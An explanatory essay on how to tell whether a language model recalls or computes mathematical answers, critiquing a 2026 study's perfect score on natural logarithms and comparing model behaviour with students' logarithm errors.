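# Recall and computation in language-model mathematics: telling them apart and reading benchmark scores

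## What it means to recall an answer and to compute one

A language model can answer a mathematics question correctly by recall or by computation. Recall means producing an answer, or part of one, from what the model stored in training; some papers call it retrieval or lookup. Computation means producing an answer by steps that depend on the given input and that work for inputs the model has never seen. A model has very probably stored 56 as the answer to 7 × 8, but it has very probably not stored the product of 73,164 and 89,427 and must work it out. A marker who sees only the final answers gives both the same credit, which makes it hard to judge from test scores what a model can do.

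A language model is a program that continues a text. It handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the program predicts well which token comes next. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product over its tokens T₁ to Tₙ:

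P(answer | question) = P(T₁ | question) × P(T₂ | question, T₁) × … × P(Tₙ | question, T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁)

A model produces the 0 after "ln(1) =" and the last digit of a long multiplication through the same token-by-token loop, so the way the text appears doesn't show whether an answer was recalled or computed. Many models also write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps, called a chain of thought, become part of the text that later tokens depend on, and a model can use them much as a person uses scratch paper.

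A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, with known answers. Well-known examples are GSM8K, MATH-500 and Humanity's Last Exam. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. Yan and colleagues object that such benchmarks score the final answer and leave many of the steps towards it unobserved, so a high score may come from a learned rule or from habits that happen to suit the test problems.

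### Logarithms

Logarithms are a useful example because some have well-known values and others take work to calculate. Another reason to use them is that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of algebra in language models, attributes one model's perfect score on logarithms to recall.

A logarithm is an exponent. The logarithm of 8 to base 2 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the logarithm of 1,000 to base 10 is also 3. In general, log_b(x) = y means that b^y = x. The natural logarithm, written ln, has base e, a constant equal to about 2.718. The exponent need not be a whole number. For example, ln(7.5) is about 2.0149. Any base to the power 0 is 1, so ln(1) = 0, and e to the power 1 is e, so ln(e) = 1.

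Three laws hold for all positive a and b:

- ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b), the product law
- ln(a/b) = ln(a) − ln(b), the quotient law
- ln(aⁿ) = n ln(a), the power law

The logarithm laws restate the rules of exponents. If a = e^x and b = e^y, then ab = e^(x+y), so the logarithm of the product is x + y. The quotient law comes from subtracting the exponents, and the power law from multiplying the exponent by n. These laws are identities, meaning equations that are true for all permitted inputs. Some papers also use the word more loosely for fixed facts such as ln(1) = 0, which can hide the difference between knowing one result and knowing a law.

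### What memory can supply

If a test question is to find ln(e), a model can answer 1 from a recalled value, meaning one stored result. It could also use the definition and work out which power of e equals e, but it doesn't need to, and the reply would look the same.

A model may have no stored value for ln(6) and still rely heavily on recall to find it. Since 6 = 2 × 3, the product law gives ln(6) = ln(2) + ln(3). Those two logarithms appear in print often enough that a model may well have stored their values, and 0.69315 + 1.09861 = 1.79176. In that case, the model recalls the law and both values, but it still has to find a useful factorization of 6, choose the law that fits, and add.

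ln(2.9) is more awkward. The quotient law gives ln(29) − ln(10), but 29 is prime, so the product law cannot break it down any further, and ln(29) is hardly a famous number. What remains is a numerical procedure. One that needs only the definition is to hunt for the right power of e. Since e^1.06 is about 2.886 and e^1.07 about 2.915, the answer lies between 1.06 and 1.07, a little under halfway along, at roughly 1.065. Narrowing the interval gives more digits, and the same hunt works for any positive number. Even here a caution applies. Printed tables of natural logarithms include 2.9, and a model whose training text contained such a table may have 1.065 as one more recalled value. An input such as 2.91737 would be a safer bet.

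A model can also recall a whole solution. Take the textbook-style exercise ln(x) + ln(x − 1) = ln(6). The product law gives x(x − 1) = 6, so x² − x − 6 = 0 and x = 3 or x = −2. Only x = 3 works, because ln(−2) has no real value. A model that met this exercise and its solution in training can write "x = 3", or reproduce the working line by line, without solving anything. If the 6 becomes a 7, the recalled solution no longer applies (x is now about 3.19), but the product law still does. A recalled value or solution covers only one case, while a recalled rule covers infinitely many, provided that the model can carry out the remaining steps.

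### Why the two are usually mixed

Hardly anyone does mathematics by computation alone. In *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, Cragg, Richardson and colleagues (2017) describe three ways people answer 5 + 7. They may retrieve 12 from memory, count on seven from five, or decompose the sum into 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12. Psychologists class decomposition as a procedure, but each step is a small sum that many adults know by heart. Cragg and colleagues suggest that adults may find decomposition less taxing for that reason. *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, a review of brain-stimulation research, also distinguishes stored arithmetic facts from knowledge of procedures. It treats the facts as crucial to complex calculation because recalling small results automatically leaves more attention for everything else.

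In the memoir *Surely You're Joking*, the physicist Richard Feynman tells a story that shows how thoroughly recall and computation can blend. Some mathematicians at Princeton were discussing the series for e^x, and Feynman remarked that it made any power of e easy to calculate. One of them, probably John Tukey, asked for e^3.3. Feynman said 27.11 and, while they looked for a table, improved it to 27.1126. Someone decided he just happened to know that one, so they asked for e^3 and then e^1.4, and he answered 20.085 and 4.05. He told them he had summed the series.

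Feynman worked from three recalled values: ln(10) = 2.3026, ln(2) = 0.69315 and e = 2.71828. The first means that e^2.3 is very nearly 10, so e^3.3 is nearly 10 × e, or 27.18, with a small correction because 2.3026 is a little more than 2.3. Likewise, e^3 is e^2.3 × e^0.7, or about 10 × 2, and e^1.4 is close to 2 × 2. Feynman had not memorized the answers, as the mathematicians suspected, nor did he have the fast general method he seemed to have. Each request happened to fall near a combination of the numbers he remembered, which he called "sheer luck". Three varied questions were too few for even very able people to discover this.

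Feynman's colleague Hans Bethe often calculated this way. To find the cube root of 2.5, he recalled the logarithm of 2.5, divided it by three, noticed that the result lay between the logarithms of 1.3 and 1.4, and interpolated to get 1.35. He calculated the root even though the logarithms came from memory. Likewise, a derivation that uses a recalled law is still a derivation. Otherwise, deriving ln(6) would require first proving the product law and whatever that proof relied on.

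The balance is harder to observe in language models. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, finds no consensus on whether models reason abstractly or depend more on memorisation and rules of thumb, and thinks they probably do both.

Recall is not a defect in itself. A score that reflects recall is misleading only when someone reads it as evidence of an ability that the items did not require. Full marks on twenty questions like ln(1), ln(e) and ln(e²) are good evidence that a model knows some standard facts and perhaps the power law, which is enough for someone who needs only those, but they are poor evidence that it will get ln(2.91737) right. If the twenty questions are labelled "logarithms", a reader may wrongly take the score to cover the whole subject.

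### A working test and its limit

Recall and computation lead to the same answer on a familiar question, so the practical way to tell them apart is to check whether the model also succeeds on inputs whose answers it could not have stored. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. The table does not contain 13 × 12, but a person who knows how to multiply can work it out. Yan and colleagues likewise define a rule as an algorithm that applies consistently across all valid inputs, and they chose addition of integers up to 2^64 for their experiments because there are far too many possible sums to memorise.

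The test allows a computation to include recall, as it should. The computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) illustrates this in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* with a thought experiment called the Summation Room. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. With Book A, the person looks up the first number as a chapter, the second as a section, and so on until they reach an entry that gives the total. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this is not adding. Such a book would also need more entries than the universe has atoms. Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for looking up a pair of digits, adding one digit to a running total, working down a column, and carrying into the next column. Levesque argues that the person using Book B is literally adding, even though they also look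 things up at every step.

A version of Book B that handles two digits at a time needs a 100 × 100 table, but following it is still addition, so the size of the table does not explain the difference. For Levesque, the difference is that a reader can see how to adapt Book B to longer lists and longer numbers with perhaps one more page, while Book A is useless beyond the entries it has. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) expresses the weakness of tables as a ratio. For a table of m entries of b bits each, the paper's measure of intelligence is log₂(m) / (mb). With 1,024 entries of ten bits that comes to about 0.001, and with about a million entries to 0.000002. A table needs a new entry for every new case, whereas a procedure such as Book B's covers new cases with almost no extra text.

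Applying the test to a real model requires an argument about what the model could have stored. Dalton studied a model whose developers had published the data from the later stages of its training, and found little exact overlap between those data and the four-digit and six-digit sums in the evaluation. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorized the answers to most of those sums during the later stages, though Dalton notes that the sums might have appeared in earlier training data.

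Consistent success on inputs that a model cannot have stored rules out stored answers as the explanation, but it does not show which procedure the model used or whether that procedure is a standard textbook method. A failure on a new input does not prove that the model relies on recall, because a system that computes can also make mistakes, such as dropping a carry.

The test is limited because a large enough table passes any finite test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. It replies by finding a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and giving the next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person but have, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster". For a longer test, the programmers would only need a longer list. Philosophers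 have since applied the example to language models, including Millière and Buckner (2024) in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

One reply to Block is that the machine could never exist. Levesque complains that "sufficiently large" often conceals "impossibly large". *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (Stuart Shieber, 2015) reports a calculation, based on the physical limits on storing and transmitting information, that a memorising machine could keep up a conversation test for a few seconds at most. This seems a good answer when the examiner may ask anything, since the table must then cover every possible question. It does not apply to a benchmark whose questions are fixed and public, because the table then needs only one entry per question, and 500 answers fit on a few sheets of paper.

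## A perfect score on logarithms and its explanation

When a language model gets an algebra problem wrong, the score does not show why. The expression may have been too deeply nested, the operation unfamiliar or the working too long. Patil, Kumar, Sinha and Mandal tried to separate such causes in *Beyond Accuracy*, the April 2026 study that attributes a perfect score on logarithms to recall. They wrote a program that generates algebra problems and checks the answers. It can make the problems harder in nine ways, which they call dimensions, changing one at a time while holding the others fixed.

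The study covered seven models: Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B. All came out in 2024 or 2025 and were small or old by December 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what the leading models can do now.

| What changes | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the expression | 5 to 751 tokens | Near zero from 501 tokens, except for Qwen3 235B |
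| Nesting of brackets | Depth 1 to 8 | 100% up to depth 4; only Qwen3 235B above zero at depth 8 |
| Operator | 12 levels | Near 100% throughout |
| Separate branches to work out and combine | 2 to 200 | 100% up to 12 branches, 0% from 30 |
| Operations inside each branch | 0 to 30 | 100% up to 2, at or near zero from 12 |
| Type of problem | 8 types | No steady trend |
| Identical terms to add up | 5 to 300 | Claude 3.5 Haiku at 100% throughout; the others drop at 25 or 60 |
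| Steps that each need the previous result | 1 to 12 | 100% up to 4 steps for most models, 0% from 10 |
| Digits in the numbers | 1 to 15 | 0% on 15-digit multiplication |

Every model's performance collapsed at between 20 and 30 branches, whatever the model's size. The authors' main conclusion from this is that the architecture all these models share has a hard limit on working memory. The identical thresholds fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a limit in the test itself, such as a cap on answer length.

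### The operator check

An operator is a mathematical operation such as addition, square root or logarithm. Patil and colleagues gave each operator a predicted difficulty score. Negation and absolute value have the lowest scores, followed by addition (5), subtraction (6), multiplication (8), division (9), square root (11), the exponential function (13), the natural logarithm (15), sine and cosine (both 17), tangent (19) and raising to a power (22). Because sine and cosine share a score, the thirteen operators fall into twelve difficulty levels.

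Before the main experiment, this order was checked on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. Each problem had one operation and single-digit numbers, with no nesting, branches or chains, so that only the operator changed. The first run had 20 problems per operator (260 in all), and the second had 100 per operator (1,300 in all). Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Between the predicted order and the order of the model's accuracies, it was 0.863 in the first run and 0.868 in the second. Powers, tangent, sine and cosine were the hardest, and negation, absolute value and addition were among the easiest, as predicted.

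Despite the high correlation, one operator, ln, was badly misplaced. The model got every ln problem right in both runs, although eight of the twelve levels should have been easier than ln.

Patil and colleagues call recall the "most plausible explanation". They say a tidy ln(x) question triggers a "lookup-style response", in which the model retrieves ln(1) = 0 or ln(e) = 1 instead of calculating a logarithm. They cite Keith Weber's 2002 study of students as a human parallel. They keep ln at 15 because, in their view, the anomaly shows a weakness in checking an order with single, isolated problems, not a fault in the order. Citing Weber, they add that people get 40% to 60% of logarithm problems wrong, and they say models pick up this difficulty from human-written mathematics.

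This reasoning makes the ranking hard to refute, because ln would have stayed at 15 whatever the score. A poor score would have confirmed that logarithms are difficult, and the authors attributed the perfect score to memory. They may be right about both the difficulty and the memory, but they ran no experiment that separates recall from computation, so their explanation is a conjecture about one model.

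The paper's explanation for the collapse on long chains also fails a simple check. It attributes the collapse to compounding errors and gives the example of a 5% error rate at each step, which it says raises the chance of at least one error above 50% by step 12. The correct figure is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A model with that error rate would still get about 54% of twelve-step problems right, but every model scored 0%.

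### Which logarithms?

The description of the check gives the number of problems but not the ln inputs, though the single-digit limit narrows them down considerably. If the inputs were whole numbers, only nine were possible, 1 to 9, so at least 91 of the 100 problems in the larger run were repeats. Allowing e as well makes ten possible inputs.

If the program drew whole numbers evenly from 1 to 9, about 11 of the 100 problems would be ln(1), and the model would need something other than ln(1) = 0 and ln(e) = 1 to answer the other 89. Those two facts alone can explain a perfect score only if almost all the problems were ln(1) or ln(e). Recall is a more believable explanation if the model has also stored the decimals for ln(2) to ln(9).

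A model could also get all nine right by storing only the logarithms of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 and deriving the rest from the laws of logarithms, or by following a numerical procedure that works equally well on a number like 2.91737. Variants of the questions with unfamiliar inputs could distinguish these possibilities, but the check didn't include any.

The small number of inputs cannot fully explain why ln stood out, because sine and cosine also had single-digit inputs and were among the hardest operators for the same model. Something about logarithms must have made them easier to remember or to work out.

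### Logarithms in earlier tests

GPT-3.5-turbo also did better on logarithms than on trigonometry in a test with a much wider range of inputs. In *The Impact of AI in Physics Education*, Yeadon and Hardy (2023) asked it for the square, square root, natural logarithm, sine or cosine of 2,500 whole numbers of one to five digits, with about 100 problems for each operation at each digit length. The model did poorly on sine and cosine once the inputs had more than one digit, but its logarithms mostly stayed within 5% of the true value even for large numbers. The two facts named by Patil and colleagues would answer hardly any of these logarithm questions, because a whole number is never e and can be 1 only in the one-digit group.

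Still, 5% is a loose standard for logarithms, because they grow slowly. The natural logarithms of all five-digit numbers lie between 9.21 and 11.52. A program that answered 10.94 every time would be within 5% of the truth for about three quarters of them. Across all five operations, GPT-3.5-turbo was within 5% on 63.2% of problems, but its answers matched the correct ones to five decimal places on only 38.1%.

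A rough logarithm is easier to find than a rough sine because a number's digit count largely determines its logarithm. For example, 48,213 is 10⁴ × 4.8213, so its logarithm is 4 × 2.3026 plus ln(4.8213), or about 9.21 + 1.57 = 10.78. A mistake in the last digits of the input would hardly change the result. The sine of 48,213 radians, however, depends on what is left after subtracting 7,673 full turns, and a small error in that subtraction can change even the sign of the answer. A model that had learned to estimate could therefore do well on logarithms and badly on sines without having stored either set of answers.

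The other relevant test was much stricter, accepting only answers within 0.001 of the true value. It comes from *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which *Beyond Accuracy* cites. Twenty-five of the test's 401 arithmetic problems asked for the logarithm of a whole number up to 1,000, to base 2, e or 10. GPT-4 got 76% of these right, ChatGPT 56%, the older InstructGPT 16%, and LLaMA 65B none. All but LLaMA did better on logarithms than on trigonometric functions, where GPT-4 scored 68%, ChatGPT 44% and InstructGPT 8%.

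Yuan and colleagues also found that ChatGPT could use the change-of-base formula, log_b(x) = ln(x)/ln(b), and get answers right to within two decimal places. For log₂(10), the formula gives 2.3026/0.6931, or about 3.322. The model recalls the formula and may well recall the two logarithms, but it still has to do the division. This is evidence that at least one model combined recall with calculation on logarithms, so "lookup" may be too simple a description. It does not show that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did the same, and the single-digit natural logarithms did not require a change of base.

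### What the tolerance lets through

A tolerance is how far a numerical answer may be from the true value and still count as correct. Patil and colleagues accept an answer within 0.05 or within 0.5% of the true value. The 0.05 tolerance is the wider of the two for logarithms below 10, which include the logarithms of all numbers from 1 to about 22,000.

An error of 0.05 in a logarithm corresponds to an error of about 5% in the number. A model asked for ln(21), which is 3.045, could give ln(20), which is 2.996, and pass, because the difference is 0.049. The same holds for every larger pair of neighboring whole numbers, since the gap between their logarithms shrinks as the numbers grow. The gap is too wide for smaller pairs, such as 19 and 20, whose logarithms differ by 0.051.

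A tolerance of 0.05 greatly reduces how much a model needs to remember, because one stored value serves every input whose logarithm lies within 0.05 of it. Each value therefore covers a stretch of 0.1. The logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 run from 0 to 6.91, so seventy well-chosen values cover them all. With the 0.001 tolerance that Yuan and colleagues used, the same range would need about 3,450. A model that also used the product law to move the decimal point would need only 24 stored logarithms for numbers from 1 to 10, together with ln(10), to pass on any number up to 1,000.

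In the single-digit check, a model that gave the logarithm of a neighboring integer would fail, because even the closest pair, ln(8) and ln(9), differ by 0.118. But an answer correctly rounded to one decimal place would always pass, because rounding changes the value by at most 0.05. For example, Patil and colleagues would accept 1.9 for ln(7), whose value is 1.946.

The tolerance also makes the two logarithm scores hard to compare. ChatGPT's 2023 answers often failed the 0.001 test despite being accurate to about two decimal places. Most of the same answers would pass at 0.05. The difference in marking, rather than in ability, might therefore account for most of the gap between ChatGPT's 56% and the 100% scored by the small Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct model.

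### How much a perfect score guarantees

Getting every item right does not prove that a model would get every similar item right. It might have been lucky, and the fewer the items, the more room there is for luck. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula for the uncertainty of a score hides this completely. For a score of θ on N items, the formula gives a 95% interval of

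θ ± 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/N)

If θ is 1, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The formula therefore makes a perfect score on three items look as certain as a perfect score on three thousand. The problem extends beyond perfect scores. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals supposed to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

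A better lower bound for a perfect score is the success rate at which a model would get every item right only 5% of the time. If the model's true success rate is p and the n items are independent, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent items, all correct | Lower bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
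| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |

For practical use, Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For a perfect score on n items, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval has a lower bound of n/(n + 3.84), which is 61% for six items and 93% for fifty. The number of items affects the lower bound much more than the choice of method does.

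That number must count only independent items, and repeats are not independent. Bowyer and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which several questions refer to one passage and a model that finds the passage easy tends to get them all right. Asking for ln(5) eleven times is more extreme, because a model that has 1.609 stored will very likely give it each time, so the last ten answers add almost no evidence. If the 100 ln problems in the Qwen check were all ln(1) or ln(e), there were only two distinct inputs, and the bound falls from 97% to 22%.

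If the check used all nine single-digit inputs, it would cover every whole number it could have included, leaving little doubt about those nine. The 72% bound in the table would still not apply to logarithms in general, because it covers only further items drawn in the same way.

### The main run

In the main experiment, all seven models scored at or near 100% on all twelve levels of operator, except that Gemma 3 12B, Ministral 8B and Llama 3 8B scored lower on the exponential function and on harder powers. No model scored below 75% on any level. The ln scores were not unusual, since models also did almost perfectly on tangent, which the authors rank as harder. If they want to explain the ln scores by recall, they also need to explain the tangent scores.

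These results show a ceiling effect, meaning that scores are so close to 100% that the test can no longer show differences. Patil and colleagues recognize that high scores do not mean all operators are equally easy. They suggest that accuracy drops steeply just beyond their hardest level, on problems that require calculus, and they read the dips on exponentials and powers as early signs of this drop. They did not test calculus problems in this study. A ceiling can also come from easy inputs and lenient marking, and the operator problems may well have had both.

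It is unclear how many problems each of these percentages represents. The paper states that there were 50 at each level, but it reports scores of 17% and 67% for bracket nesting and for operations inside branches. Neither score is possible with 50 problems, because each problem would be worth two percentage points and every score would be an even number. Six problems could produce both scores, with one and four correct. Larger sets such as twelve could too, as could a set of 50 from which the authors dropped a few unreadable answers.

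The paper's conclusion recommends a shorter test with 50 problems per dimension. If the main run also had 50 per dimension, each of the eight nesting depths would have had about six problems, and each of the twelve chain lengths about four. That fits the reported chain scores of 25% and 50%, since scores on four problems are multiples of 25%. The operator dimension also has twelve levels, so a perfect score on ln would then rest on about four problems and support a lower bound of only 47% on the success rate. This count is a guess from the percentages, but the authors should clarify it, because 50 independent problems would raise the bound to 94%.

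The paper's results on length are also inconsistent: it reports that all models stay above 67% up to 51 tokens, but also that Gemma 3 12B fails completely at 51 tokens. Neither problem affects the Qwen check, which had its own stated counts of 20 and 100 per operator, but they make it unwise to rely on small differences in the main results.

### Known identities elsewhere in the study

All seven models scored 100% on algebraic identities, one of the eight problem types, while most scored near zero on factoring quadratics. The authors had expected problems with more valid methods of solution to be harder. These results showed the opposite, since an identity can usually be rewritten in many ways and factoring has a standard method. They conclude that familiarity and pattern recognition matter more than the number of valid methods.

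Recall could well produce this contrast. An identity such as (x + 3)² = x² + 6x + 9 follows directly from a general law that appears in algebra textbooks. To factor x² + 5x − 84, a model has to find two numbers whose product is −84 and whose sum is 5. No law gives these numbers, 12 and −7, without a search. In the first case, though, the model would be recalling a rule rather than a single value like ln(1) = 0, which Patil and colleagues also call an identity.

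Near-zero scores on such a common school exercise could also come from marking errors, since a factored quadratic or a pair of roots has more than one part and a marking program may fail to read it. Yuan and colleagues ran into a similar problem with logarithms. When they didn't instruct ChatGPT to act as a calculator, it explained its working, which sometimes caused errors when a program extracted the final number. *Beyond Accuracy* would need to show some of the rejected factorizations to rule out marking errors.

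In the other result, Claude 3.5 Haiku added up to 300 identical terms without an error. Llama 3 8B began failing at 25 terms, and Gemma 3 12B alternated between passing and failing. To test whether arithmetic was the obstacle, the authors wrote paired control problems that used the same arithmetic but required no counting. They attribute the failures to losing count, and think Haiku avoided this by turning repeated addition into multiplication (a + a + … + a = K × a, where K is the number of terms).

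That shortcut would be sound, because the identity holds for every a and every K. Someone who adds 300 sevens by writing 300 × 7 has understood the problem better than someone who adds them one at a time. But the shortcut requires the value of K. Unless the problem stated the number of terms, Haiku had to count them before multiplying, which the other models supposedly could not do. The recalled law may explain how Haiku avoided 299 additions, but not how it got the count right.

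## What students' right and wrong answers show

*Beyond Accuracy* supports its explanation of the perfect ln score by comparing the model to students who answer from memory. In *Students' Understanding of Logarithmic Function Notation*, Kenney (2005) interviewed two first-year college students, Anna and Lynn, who seem to have done this. They had just finished a lesson on exponential and logarithmic functions. Kenney showed them twelve cards with logarithmic expressions or equations and asked what came to mind. Both said that log(10), where the base is 10, equals 1 because 10 to the power 1 is 10. They also said that ln(e) equals 1, but their only explanation was that they knew from class that the natural logarithm and e "cancel each other out".

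Anna and Lynn worked out log(10) from the definition but only recalled that ln(e) = 1. The same argument would have worked for ln(e), since e to the power 1 is e. The word "cancel" has some basis, because the natural logarithm undoes raising e to a power, but neither student could say this.

### One logarithm and two

Both students also solved log₇(2x + 1) = 2. They rewrote it as 2x + 1 = 7², which gives x = 24. They had already failed, however, on the first task of the interview, an equation with two logarithms:

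log₅(x) + log₅(x + 4) = 1

The product law turns log₅(x) + log₅(x + 4) = 1 into x(x + 4) = 5, so x = 1 or x = −5, and only x = 1 works. Lynn removed the logarithms, solved x + x + 4 = 1 and got −3/2. Anna multiplied x by x + 4 but also dropped the logarithm, which gave her x(x + 4) = 1. She did not check the solutions, 0.236 and −4.236. The positive one makes the left side of the original equation log₅(1), which is 0 instead of 1.

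Kenney concludes that the students had solved the equation with one logarithm by rote. Their failure with two logarithms does not by itself show that, because only that equation requires the product law. A student could know what a logarithm is without knowing how to combine two of them. Anna even correctly described log₅(x + 4) as the power of 5 that gives x + 4. A fairer test would be log₇(2x + 1) = 1/2, which looks less familiar but needs only the definition.

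The card log₄(−16) is better evidence for Kenney's view. Both students converted it to exponential form and then tried one power of 4 after another on a calculator. They never found an answer but thought there probably was one. No real power of 4 is negative, so they knew how to rewrite a logarithm but did not firmly grasp what the rewritten question meant.

Lynn's case also shows that a student can remember a rule and still fail to use it. When she saw log(xy) on a card, she expanded it to log(x) + log(y), but she had not applied the rule in reverse to the sum in the equation. After Kenney helped her reach the correct solution, she remembered having done such problems that way and said that her own method "seemed so much easier".

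Kenney chose Anna and Lynn partly because they had got a similar equation wrong on a test, so their answers don't show how common the mistake is. A questionnaire for 59 students in another precalculus class gives a better idea. It included the equation log(x) + log(x + 9) = 1, whose solution is x = 1. Twenty-two students used a correct method, 21 cancelled the logarithms, and 16 could not do the problem at all. Cancelling gives 2x + 9 = 1 and x = −4, which has no real logarithm.

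On another question, 35 of the 59 students said that ln(x) and log(x) were equivalent, although their course used log for base 10. If the two were equivalent, ln(e) would be about 0.434. A student could believe they were equivalent and still write ln(e) = 1 from memory.

### A right answer from a wrong rule

Students can get a right answer without understanding through faulty reasoning as well as by recalling a value. Ganesan and Dindyal (2014), in *An Investigation of Students' Errors in Logarithms*, gave 89 Year 9 students in Singapore a 16-item test without calculators and interviewed ten of them. One of the ten, student J, had written a correct answer, 1, on the test without showing any working. In the interview, J gave the same answer but explained it wrongly. J vaguely remembered that subtraction and division are connected in logarithms, and swapped one for the other.

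Suppose a student believes that log a − log b equals log a divided by log b. For log₂(16) − log₂(4), the correct calculation is 4 − 2 = 2, and the student's is 4/2 = 2. Because the answers match, a teacher cannot detect the mistake with this question, even by asking it repeatedly. If the 16 becomes 32, the correct answer is 5 − 2 = 3, but the student gets 5/2 = 2.5.

Ganesan and Dindyal found that 9 students in the top third of the class, 23 in the middle third and 31 in the bottom third misused laws or definitions. The 31 must be nearly all of the weakest students. The pattern reversed for failing to check solutions against the original equation, with counts of 24, 18 and 7. Ganesan and Dindyal suspect that the stronger students were overconfident. A simpler explanation is that only students who reach a solution can fail to check it, and the weakest students often did not get that far. Similarly,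 a weak model and a strong one may make different kinds of mistakes simply because they stop at different points in a problem.

### Rules carried too far

An overgeneralized rule is a correct rule that someone applies where it does not hold. One example is

log(a + b) = log a + log b

The false rule log(a + b) = log a + log b copies the way multiplication works with brackets, as in 3(a + b) = 3a + 3b. But log is a function, not a number multiplying the bracket. With base 10, a = 10 and b = 90, the left side is log(100) = 2. The right side is 1 + 1.954 = 2.954, which is log(10 × 90).

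The false rule log a + log b = log(a + b) gives the right answer whenever a + b = ab, because log a + log b equals log(ab). The only positive whole numbers that fit are 2 and 2, but pairs such as 3 and 1.5 fit too. If test writers choose numbers carelessly, students can get an item right by making the mistake it should catch.

Cancelling the logarithms may have a similar origin. If log₅(x) = log₅(7), a student can correctly conclude that x = 7. Lynn's method applies the same step to an equation with a sum on one side and a plain 1 on the other, where the step is invalid.

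In *Working with Logarithms* (2005), Chua and Wood tested 81 secondary students at two Singapore schools with questions sorted by the level of thinking required. The students could do routine calculations but struggled with the more demanding questions. Here too, many errors came from applying familiar algebra too widely, not from a lack of knowledge.

Kelecsényi and Osztényiné Krauczi (2026), in *Error analysis of logarithm problems*, give more detailed counts. They examined 156 solutions by first-year engineering and computer science students in Hungary, who had to place logarithmic expressions on a number line or put them in order without a calculator. After removing careless slips, they found 96 errors:

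- 41 distorted a rule or a definition
- 25 misused the information in the question, for example by making the logarithm disappear
- 21 were technical errors, such as faulty arithmetic or missing brackets
- 9 used mathematical notation incorrectly

Of the 41 distortions, 31 were traced to older knowledge that students had applied to logarithms without adjusting it. Students made the most errors, 26, with the law for sums and differences.

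The numbers in a question can also make a particular mistake more likely. In one of the Hungarian expressions, the numbers inside the logarithms added up to a power of the base, which led to nine errors. A student could make the same mistake with log₂(3) + log₂(5) by adding 3 and 5 to get log₂(8), which is exactly 3. The correct answer is log₂(15), or about 3.91.

In 2022, Kelecsényi and Osztényiné Krauczi gave a new task to 139 students from a later class. The task used numbers close to notable values, but not the notable values themselves. Students got an average of 23% of the parts right, compared with 61% and 55% on the two earlier tasks. Errors per student doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.2, but the mix of error types did not change significantly.

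We would expect this if familiar values had let students with shaky rules answer correctly. But the new task also required students to justify their answers, and it marked only 0 and 1 on the number line, so they had to estimate. Because both the class and the task were different, we cannot tell how much of the drop came from the unfamiliar values.

Some students did work out values they could not recall. Ten of the 101 who did the first number-line task used estimation, and seven of those ten got it right. Kastberg's *Understanding Mathematical Concepts* (2002) lists successive approximation among the ways college algebra students investigated logarithms. Successive approximation is the same basic idea as searching for the right power of e.

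### Knowing how and knowing why

Ganesan and Dindyal use a distinction from Richard Skemp's *The Psychology of Learning Mathematics*. A student with instrumental understanding can use an appropriate rule without knowing why it works, while a student with relational understanding can also work out the rule and explain it. Both can write ln(6) = ln(2) + ln(3), but only the second can explain that this is true because multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. The second student can also rebuild the law after forgetting it, and has a reason to reject log(a + b) = log a + log b.

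The distinction between instrumental and relational understanding is different from the one between recall and computation. Many people can do long multiplication without being able to explain it. They are still computing, because their procedure works on numbers they have never seen. The same is true of the person who follows the pamphlet in Levesque's Summation Room. A missing explanation is therefore weak evidence of recall by itself. It is stronger evidence in Anna and Lynn's case because they had no other way to find or check ln(e).

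APOS (action, process, object, schema) theory describes how this kind of understanding may develop. At the action stage, a student can carry out a calculation step by step, such as 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 for 2⁵. At the process stage, the student can think about exponentiation without performing each step, and can reverse it. Finding log₂(32) requires this reversal, because the student starts from 32 and must work out how many 2s to multiply. A student still at the action stage may calculate 2⁵ easily but need to remember the answer to log₂(32), or a trick for finding it.

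At the object stage, the student can also treat log₂(32) as a number in its own right and add it to other logarithms. A schema connects all these ideas. Kenney uses a related theory to explain why the second logarithm caused so much trouble. In Kenney's account, Anna and Lynn saw a logarithm as an instruction to rewrite something, but not as an object they could combine with another.

### What did Weber find?

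Patil and colleagues cite Keith Weber's 2002 paper *Students' Understanding of Exponential and Logarithmic Functions* for both the recall pattern in students and the 40% to 60% error rate.

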